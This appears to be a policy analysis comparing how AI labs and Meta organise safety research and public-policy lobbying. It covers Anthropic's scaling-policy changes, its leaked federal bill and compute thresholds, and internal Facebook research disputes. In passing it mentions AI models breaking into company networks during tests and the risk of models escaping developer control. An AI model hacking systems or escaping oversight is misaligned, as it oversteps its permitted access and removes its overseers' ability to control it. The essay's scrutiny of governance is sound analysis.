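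Illinois's audit provisions survived, however, which suggests that the labs did not have complete control. Every state bill in the comparison also requires protecting models from theft, which Anthropic's template did not cover. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed and was "not the limiting factor". This is his own account of mostly private negotiations.

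The comparison is also small, covering one vetoed bill, three laws, and two bills still at an early stage in Michigan and Massachusetts. CSIS itself prefers to say that companies and governments developed their rules together. Many of the same people worked on several of the documents. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, for example, helped write both California's report on AI policy and part of the European code. The usual threshold for deciding which models a law covers came from a 2023 order by President Biden. Because the documents share so many people and sources, it's hard to say how much of any law came from a lab's researchers.

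### Present harms

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that since its first safety policy, Anthropic has focused on possible catastrophes and neglected harm from existing AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors. People have already used Claude for fraud and, according to security researchers, to steal data from the Mexican government.

The state laws have a similar emphasis. CSIS found that every American bill it examined covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most also cover loss of control over a model. Anthropic's red team studies much the same subjects. The European code also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to people's rights, so a law on advanced models can address more than catastrophes.

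Anthropic can point to a good deal of work on present harms. Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, cites the company's reports on misuse and its scenarios for economic disruption, though not in response to Khlaaf. The line between present and future harm has also moved. In 2023, it was a prediction that a model would break into company networks, and by the summer of 2026 this had happened during the labs' own tests. A law about catastrophes also doesn't prevent legislators from passing other laws about fraud or children's safety.

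This is a better answer to Khlaaf on research than on advocacy. The federal bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026 would have let the government block a model only over biological weapons, cyberattacks or the model's escape from its developer. The company has economists and a team that investigates misuse, so a lack of in-house research can't explain why the bill left out job losses and fraud. Anthropic's leaders chose which findings belonged in it. They may sincerely have thought catastrophes were the most urgent problem, or they may have thought rules on everyday harms would cost the company more.

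### Dropping the promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer committed it to stop on its own if it couldn't show that a model was safe enough. The company gave the political climate as one reason.

A draft presidential order leaked in late 2025 dismissed SB 53 as based on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophe, according to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. The draft also attributed such laws to people using fear to pursue regulatory capture. The final order, issued in December, set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

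A company that pauses while its rivals carry on may lose influence without making anyone safer. That alone can't explain why Anthropic changed its mind, because it already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. The argument is stronger if Anthropic had expected governments to bind every company eventually and then stopped expecting it. Khlaaf's simpler explanation was that Anthropic wanted to show it was "open for business". Amodei later defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

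Politics seems to have influenced the safety framework here, although the spread of frameworks into law would suggest the opposite. Jack Clark still ran both public policy and the red team that month, but no public evidence shows that he took part in the decision. A chief executive could equally have made the same decision if different people had led the two functions.

The change also exposed a weakness in the laws. If a statute requires developers to follow their own frameworks, a company can reduce its legal duties by rewriting its framework. Nathan Calvin, the safety advocate who listed his complaints about Anthropic in October, noted that Anthropic had also written a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" that put no binding limits on how it used models internally. Amodei defended this on grounds of flexibility too.

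By September, Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down, which is consistent with objecting only to a pause that Anthropic would have to make alone. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questioned whether the industry should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. The leading company might well lose less than its competitors from an agreed slowdown.

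### The leaked federal bill

In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Safety advocates found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July.

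*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main provisions. The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would check the labs and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. The labs could pay them, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The bill would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

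Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that evaluators could certify themselves under the bill, and that Commerce could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. If an evaluator warned that a model was about to escape its developer's control, Commerce would have to make its own case in court, and the judge would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluator. The judge would have to weigh the harm that a ban would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Calvin pointed out that the bill did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

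The bill would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, objected that a law overriding the states should at least create federal rules that could change with the technology.

Hashim credited the draft with better provisions on company security than the FRONTIER Act, and with addressing models that escape and AI that automates AI research. The FRONTIER Act had gaps too, at least in its June version. Bullock couldn't tell from that version what would happen to a developer that hired an auditor and then ignored the auditor's advice.

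Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes at length. He wrote that congressional offices had wanted to see what the company's published proposals would look like as a bill, and that the text didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. He said the danger thresholds came from California law, but that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. He thought a power to halt models needed protection against abuse, but he promised to revise the wording on state laws.

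Fear of abuse was understandable after June, when the government had used export controls against Fable 5 without a procedure designed for the purpose. Mowshowitz replied that an emergency power should let the government take the model down first, with the company arguing its case afterwards. He added that Commerce might get information about a lab's internal work only through the evaluator the lab had chosen.

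Amodei went further than Cimino in December. He said that he hadn't read the text, that his team had turned some concepts into a complete document when they were supposed to do less, and that the language on state law was too broad, but maintained that the company's position hadn't changed (EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026)). In November he had published a stronger outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he asks for laws that require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the labs, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a way to slow the most advanced development. He also wants federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

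His explanation is believable, since chief executives don't read everything, but also convenient. It means the one person known to be above both the researchers and the lobbyists did not check the bill against the company's own warnings. Those warnings had become much more serious by October. In September Amodei had cited the risk of losing control of AI and called for a slower pace, and Cimino said those ideas were too new to put into legislative language.

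The draft's choice of dangers reflects safety research. Its weakest parts, on blocking models and overriding the states, would mainly protect Anthropic from the government, and no safety finding obviously supports them. Hashim took a similar view, describing the bill as the work of a company the executive branch had targeted. Any large company in that position might have written something similar, regardless of who managed its researchers.

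### Laws that count computing power

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, each a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models had advanced the state of the art.

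Legislators set thresholds by computing power because they can do so without waiting for anyone to test a model. They also hoped these thresholds would single out the most capable models. Kaplan's figures show that they no longer do so reliably, and he attributed most of the recent growth in ability to better methods. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given hacking ability to a third each year. A model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations this year would take 10²⁶ next year and about 3.3 × 10²⁵ the year after, falling below the threshold while remaining just as dangerous.

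In May, outside estimates already suggested that the laws covered very few models. CSIS reported that the research group Epoch AI knew of three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and about fifteen trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The European Union's strictest duties start at 10²⁵, so on those estimates they covered about six times as many models. European officials can also designate a smaller model as dangerous.

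Anthropic probably still has duties under SB 53. Kaplan wrote "most", so at least one model may have exceeded the limit, and the company has published a compliance framework as if the law applied to it. But the law requires a report on a new model's risks only if that model is over the limit. Publishing the same information about other models is voluntary.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller models could prove as dangerous as the largest ones, and that a law based on model size might give people a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An early version of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature on dangerous smaller developers, but legislators dropped that requirement.

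When legislators were debating these limits, Anthropic knew how much computing power it used, but the legislators had to rely on estimates that Kaplan says were usually too high. It isn't known whether Anthropic told any of them privately. Its later disclosure went against its narrow interest, because it gave legislators a reason to regulate models that the existing limits miss.

Laws could instead regulate models by what they can do, which would make in-house research matter much more. A lab can't easily change how many operations it has used, but it can choose how hard to test a model. Like Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, it could use that choice to influence whether the law applied. Outsiders would therefore need to choose the tests, or at least repeat them. Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a law could still keep a lower limit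 on it to decide which models someone must test.

### OpenAI's positions over the same years

OpenAI first asked for stricter rules than the states later passed. CSIS notes that in 2023 the company openly supported licences for powerful models. The following year it opposed SB 1047. By September 2026 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, was promoting "reverse federalism", in which large states adopt similar rules that amount to a national standard. Curi (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* that the company had influenced the laws in California and New York. Amodei claims that Anthropic also played a key role in SB 53.

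Two labs with different politics helped shape laws that resembled their own frameworks. Anthropic's red team was part of its policy division when SB 53 passed, but there is no public report that OpenAI's model testers worked under Lehane. A combined role therefore isn't needed to explain why the labs' procedures became law. It would be enough that each lab already had a framework and wanted a rule that was easy to comply with.

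OpenAI's models became far more capable between 2023 and 2025. If its safety findings had determined its advocacy, one would expect it to have asked for stricter rules, but it moved from calling for licences to calling for transparency. The company may have concluded that licensing was a bad idea, but the change also followed the political mood.

Anthropic moved the other way, from backing disclosure in 2025 to backing compulsory audits and speed limits in late 2026, after its own models had broken into real systems. Its research could well have caused the change. But stricter laws had also become easier to pass by then, and Amodei says Anthropic had always pushed for the strongest rules it thought politically possible (凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a Chinese report on his December post). Karpf notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded favourably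 to Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. If legislators lose interest in AI safety again, the positions the two companies take then will be better evidence of how much their research influences their policy.

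## Where Meta, Microsoft and Google DeepMind place the two functions

Outsiders can mostly only guess how a shared manager affected researchers at Anthropic or OpenAI. At Meta, called Facebook until 2021, employees have described what happened when the people who lobbied governments also influenced safety decisions. Microsoft has an office that handles both internal AI rules and public policy, but there seem to be no comparable leaks about how it works. The best-known complaints about withheld research at Google DeepMind concern competition rather than politics.

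### Lobbyists with a say over posts

Deciding which posts to remove creates a conflict similar to the one in safety research. Staff have to judge whether a post breaks a rule, or whether a change to the news feed would reduce harm, and the answer may anger a politician their colleagues are trying to please.

The fullest account is *Political Influences on Content Policy*, a memo that a departing Facebook data scientist posted internally in December 2020. According to the memo, the company routinely consulted its public policy and communications staff when enforcing its rules, drafting new ones and designing the algorithms that choose what users see, and those teams often blocked changes that could harm powerful political actors.

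Anchorage Daily News' *How conservatives learned to wield power inside Facebook* (2020) describes a dispute over publishers that Facebook had labelled "repeat offenders" for spreading misinformation. In early 2020, public policy staff contested several of these labels, mostly on behalf of large conservative publishers such as Breitbart. They described one publisher as "extremely sensitive" and willing to complain in public about bias. According to the article, Republicans were pressing Facebook at the time with unproven claims of bias, while Congress and the Justice Department investigated the company.

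The pattern of appeals is weaker evidence of political favouritism than it seems. If 80 of every 100 penalised publishers were conservative, and policy staff contested one penalty in ten regardless of politics, about eight of every ten appeals would help conservatives. But a higher number of penalised conservatives can't explain why staff gave a publisher's likely reaction as a reason for leniency.

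In an example closer to safety research, Facebook in July 2020 vetoed changes to how it recommended groups because they might have upset political actors during the US election campaign. An employee quoted in the Facebook memo had also seen the company roll back safeguards that worked because it feared how the public and policymakers would respond. In these cases the safety staff were free to reach their own conclusions, but whether anyone acted on them depended on political considerations.

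### The India case

In August 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ankhi Das, Facebook's top public policy executive in India, had opposed applying the company's hate-speech rules to T. Raja Singh, a state legislator from the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), and to other Hindu nationalists. Staff had flagged their posts for promoting violence. According to The Wire's summary, Das feared damaging the company's relationship with the BJP. Fortune (2020) reported that Facebook deleted posts by Singh and three others only after the Journal asked about them.

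Facebook acknowledged that Das had raised the political fallout, but said her opposition was not the only reason Singh stayed on the platform. Ajit Mohan, who ran Facebook India, denied that the company favoured any party. He said the public policy team could not decide such cases and that the content policy team was separate and independent, according to *Facebook India Policy Chief Das Steps Down After Row Over BJP Bias*.

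Even if Mohan was right about India, he may have missed that an adviser without a vote can have a lot of influence when the people who do vote work for the same executive. Members of the content policy team had told a colleague that they felt pressure to make recommendations that suited policymakers. They blamed the fact that their team and the public policy team shared "a common root", meaning a common superior.

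### Calls for a firewall

Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, had made this criticism in May 2020, three months before the India story. He objected that one department was responsible for "both the rules of the platform and keeping governments happy". He added that, outside the United States, the heads of local policy teams generally came from the ruling party. He wanted a different vice-president to represent each interest, so that the two would have to argue.

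Employees made similar proposals that year. In September, one called for a firewall around the content moderation teams, like the one between advertising and editorial staff at a newspaper, according to The Irish Times' *Employees pleaded with Facebook to stop letting politicians bend rules*. Twitter already had a firewall between the two functions, and Google's content and public policy teams already answered to different executives, according to a Politico comparison carried by Business Insider.

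The case for consulting public policy staff was reasonable, since they could translate posts, explain local politics and warn of legal risks. The memo's author replied that an independent team could do all of this. A colleague worried that ignoring politics might provoke governments and "hasten our own demise", which would also end whatever good the company did.

Facebook did not tell the Financial Times what had come of the proposals, according to the Irish Times, which carried the story. Its spokesman Joe Osborne denied that the company put profit before safety, and pointed to $13 billion of investment and more than 40,000 staff working on safety. Joel Kaplan, then head of public policy, had said earlier that he consistently pushed for fair treatment of all publishers. In these replies, neither man addressed whether the same executives should handle both jobs.

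A firewall might not have been enough, because senior executives, sometimes including chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, made the final decision on some prominent posts, and Zuckerberg also had to deal with governments. The two functions still looked close in January 2025, when Kaplan replaced Nick Clegg as head of global policy (Weldon, 2025, *What Meta’s new policy hire may mean for its social networks*). That month Kaplan announced looser content rules on immigration and gender (Tech Policy Press, *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*). On the same day Zuckerberg said Meta needed the US government's support to resist censorship abroad.

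### The leaked research on teenagers

Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave Congress and US regulators a large set of the company's internal documents in 2021. *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021) accused Facebook of repeatedly misleading the public about what its research showed about children's safety. The best-known finding came from a slide about Instagram, which Facebook owns: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls."

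Facebook's head of research, Pratiti Raychoudhury, replied in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021) that the figure covered only girls who already said they had body image issues. Of those girls, 22 per cent said Instagram made them feel better about the issue and 45.5 per cent said it made no difference, which leaves 32.5 per cent who felt worse. On the 11 other issues in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The survey recorded what girls believed, so it could not show what Instagram had caused.

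Raychoudhury was right that the slide overstated the result. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the finding rested on about 150 respondents. Even if they had been a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 32.5 per cent would run from about 25 to 40 per cent. Raychoudhury explained that internal slides highlighted the worst results because staff used them to find things to fix. Internal documents can therefore overstate problems too, and any leaked red team reports from an AI lab might do the same.

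But Raychoudhury, the head of research, was also contributing to Facebook's political defence, regardless of whom the research department reported to. Raychoudhury published the reply four days before the company's head of safety testified to a Senate subcommittee, and Facebook released the two main sets of slides only the day before the hearing.

Facebook also attacked Haugen's credentials. It said she had worked there for less than two years and had testified more than six times that she did not work on the subject in question (Good Morning America, *Whistleblower blasts Facebook's for lack of transparency when lives are on the*, 2021). That is a fair reason to discount her opinions about the research on teenagers, but not to discount the documents.

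Haugen's complaint about the company's structure was nearly the opposite of Stamos's. She told the Senate that the growth teams were too separate from the teams that studied harm, so new growth projects kept undoing safety measures, according to Rev's transcript, *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Testifies*. Both could be right, because researchers who never talk to product teams can't get a problem fixed, but they may also need protection from colleagues whose job is to placate a government.

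She also described a subtler discouragement. Her counter-espionage team could handle only a third of the cases it knew about, and even a basic detection system would have found many more. A team that overloaded has little reason to look for more cases, even if no one tells it to stop.

### Lawyers and the virtual-reality studies

Meta tightened its control over research after Haugen's disclosures, according to two former researchers who testified to the Senate in September 2025. According to *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), researchers on sensitive subjects had to show a company lawyer their plans, data and reports at every stage. Sattizahn also alleges that Meta restricted topics and questions, softened or deleted findings, and had some recordings and notes destroyed.

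His most specific example concerns the company's virtual-reality headsets. In one study, 44 per cent of users reported some kind of harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances. Harm in virtual reality caused anxiety or stress for 47 per cent of women and 23 per cent of men. He says Meta then removed the questions about psychological harm from his research because it considered the data too "risky" to have. If so, the research was distorted at the design stage, and people who read only the later studies would not know that questions had been removed.

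Cayce Savage, who led research on young people's safety in virtual reality, also had a legal counterpart who told her what she could and couldn't study. In *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), she says she can't say what share of children experience bullying, sexual assault or solicitation in virtual reality, because Meta would not let her measure it. Scrutiny of her research kept increasing, and she doubts that the reports she wrote in early 2022 would have been allowed a year later.

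Meta called the claims "nonsense" and said they were based on selectively leaked documents. It said it had never had a blanket ban on research with young people, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies related to its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, on issues including youth safety (Roll Call's *Whistleblowers tell Senate panel Meta hid VR harms* (2025)). But readers can't judge the allegation from the number of approvals without also knowing how many studies Meta refused or edited. Meta could have approved 180 studies and refused 20, and those 20 might have been the ones measuring how often adults solicited children. Selectively leaked documents can reveal refusals and edits, but they don't show how common these were relative to approvals.

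Sattizahn and Savage blame lawyers and company leaders, not the public policy department, so a firewall between research and lobbying would have done little to help them. An independent grants board likewise did little about the tobacco lawyers' special projects.

Outside pressure seems to have had opposite effects at Meta. Savage says the company built parental controls for virtual reality only after regulators pressed it, but the fear of further leaks made research harder. Federal rules on children's privacy also gave Meta a reason not to learn its users' ages. Savage explains that the company would have to remove users it acknowledged were under age, which would reduce the user numbers it reports to shareholders. Grossman's theory of disclosure assumes buyers know that the seller has the relevant information, but a company that expects to have to disclose such information may prefer not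 to collect it.

### Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI sets the company's internal rules for developing and using AI and also works on public policy. Amanda Craig Deckard leads a global public policy team within the office, according to her Microsoft staff profile. Natasha Crampton, the chief responsible AI officer, heads the office and has travelled to Britain to meet policymakers and explain the company's approach, according to Microsoft. She still had that title in September 2026, when she wrote for Microsoft's *Responsible AI* blog.

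Crampton's role is combined in the strict sense only if it includes directing safety research, and writing rules is not the same as testing models. In some ways the office is more like Facebook's old policy department than Anthropic's red team. But Facebook's rules applied to politicians who could retaliate, while Microsoft's apply mainly to its own engineers and customers. A government would have less reason to demand an exception from Microsoft, unless it wanted to buy something the rules forbade.

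Distortion is more likely in the advocacy, which may come to favour laws that Microsoft already complies with. According to Deckard's profile, her team wants AI policies to be "effective and interoperable", which means, in part, that different countries' rules should fit together. That would spare many companies duplicated work, but would especially help one that, like Microsoft, sells almost everywhere. The arrangement also helps legislators, because people who have had to apply a rule inside a large company can tell them which parts don't work.

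It is unclear who supervises Crampton. If her manager also runs government relations, a lobbying priority could override an internal rule with little debate. If she reports to an engineering executive, she would probably face more pressure from product launches than from lobbying. The lack of public complaints from her staff is only weak evidence that the office works well, because outsiders knew little about Facebook's vetoes until employees leaked the details.

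### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In August 2026, Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that some engineers thought Google was absorbing the lab. A Google spokesperson said the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

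Nolan names neither the lab's head of safety research nor its head of policy, and it isn't established who holds those posts. If both work inside the lab, their common superior is Kavukcuoglu or someone below him. If Google's own policy department does the advocacy, it is probably Pichai, who is also responsible for the search business and the cloud contracts.

More is known about how the lab controls publications. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former scientists, that DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting (The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025)). Researchers needed several approvals to publish, and some papers faced a six-month embargo, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The changes were meant to protect Google's competitive position.

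If the six-month embargo applied to a study of AI's hacking abilities, those abilities would have grown about 2.4-fold by the time legislators read the study, at the rate Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026. The reports don't establish that the embargo covered safety research.

Researchers also told the Financial Times that the lab had held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models (Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*). Withholding the first kind is ordinary selective reporting in the company's favour. The second is harder to explain that way, because publishing a rival's weaknesses would make Google look better. Perhaps managers wanted to avoid a quarrel in which each lab publicised the other's flaws. That would suit both companies, but officials would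 lose one of their few outside sources on unsafe models.

Safety researchers at the lab have also struggled to influence company policy. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on the safety team, argued against the deal inside the company for months and tried to enlist Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. He resigned in June. A protest letter signed by more than 580 employees didn't change the contract either. An executive in charge of both research and policy might have given Turner a better hearing, but might also have been the person who negotiated the contract.

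### Six companies compared

The table gives the latest date for which each fact is known. "Not established" does not mean that a company keeps the answer secret.

| Company | Head of safety research | Head of policy | Common superior | Who approves publication | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Not established | Joel Kaplan (January 2025) | Not established | Lawyers reviewed sensitive studies, according to Sattizahn and Savage (2021 to 2024) | Oversight Board, for individual posts (2020); none established for research |
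| Microsoft | Not established; Natasha Crampton heads responsible AI (September 2026) | Not established; Amanda Craig Deckard leads the policy team in Crampton's office (undated) | Crampton, for internal AI rules and that policy team; otherwise not established | Not established | US government testing agreement (May 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Not established | Not established | Not established | Several approvals needed, approvers not established (April 2025) | US government testing agreement (May 2026) |
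| Anthropic | Jack Clark, red team (March 2026); Evan Hubinger, alignment (September 2026) | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (August 2026) | Daniela or Dario Amodei (August 2026) | Not announced for the Anthropic Institute (March 2026) | US government testing agreement (May 2026); METR review (October 2026) |
| OpenAI | Mia Glaese (July 2026) | Chris Lehane (November 2026) | Not established | Not established | US government testing agreement (May 2026); British tests (September 2026) |
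| xAI | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | US government testing agreement (May 2026) |

Of the conduct discussed here, Facebook's exemptions for politicians and publishers are the most plausible result of its structure. Internal accounts identify the department that intervened and its political reasons, and employees on the other side blamed the superior they shared with that department. The comparison with Twitter and Google shows that a different structure was possible, but not that it worked better, because nobody seems to have counted how often those companies made exceptions for powerful people.

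Control over unwelcome research matches a company's structure much less closely. Lawyers controlled it at Meta, and publication reviewers did at Google DeepMind. At OpenAI, Miles Brundage complained of publishing limits before the economists moved to a new manager. These companies organised their research differently, but each was studying a product it wanted to sell, which gave people a reason to withhold results.

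The outside checks don't depend on where a company places the two functions either, since five of the six companies have made much the same agreement with the US government. Officials test models under those agreements, but they would not find out that a company had deleted a question from a user survey.
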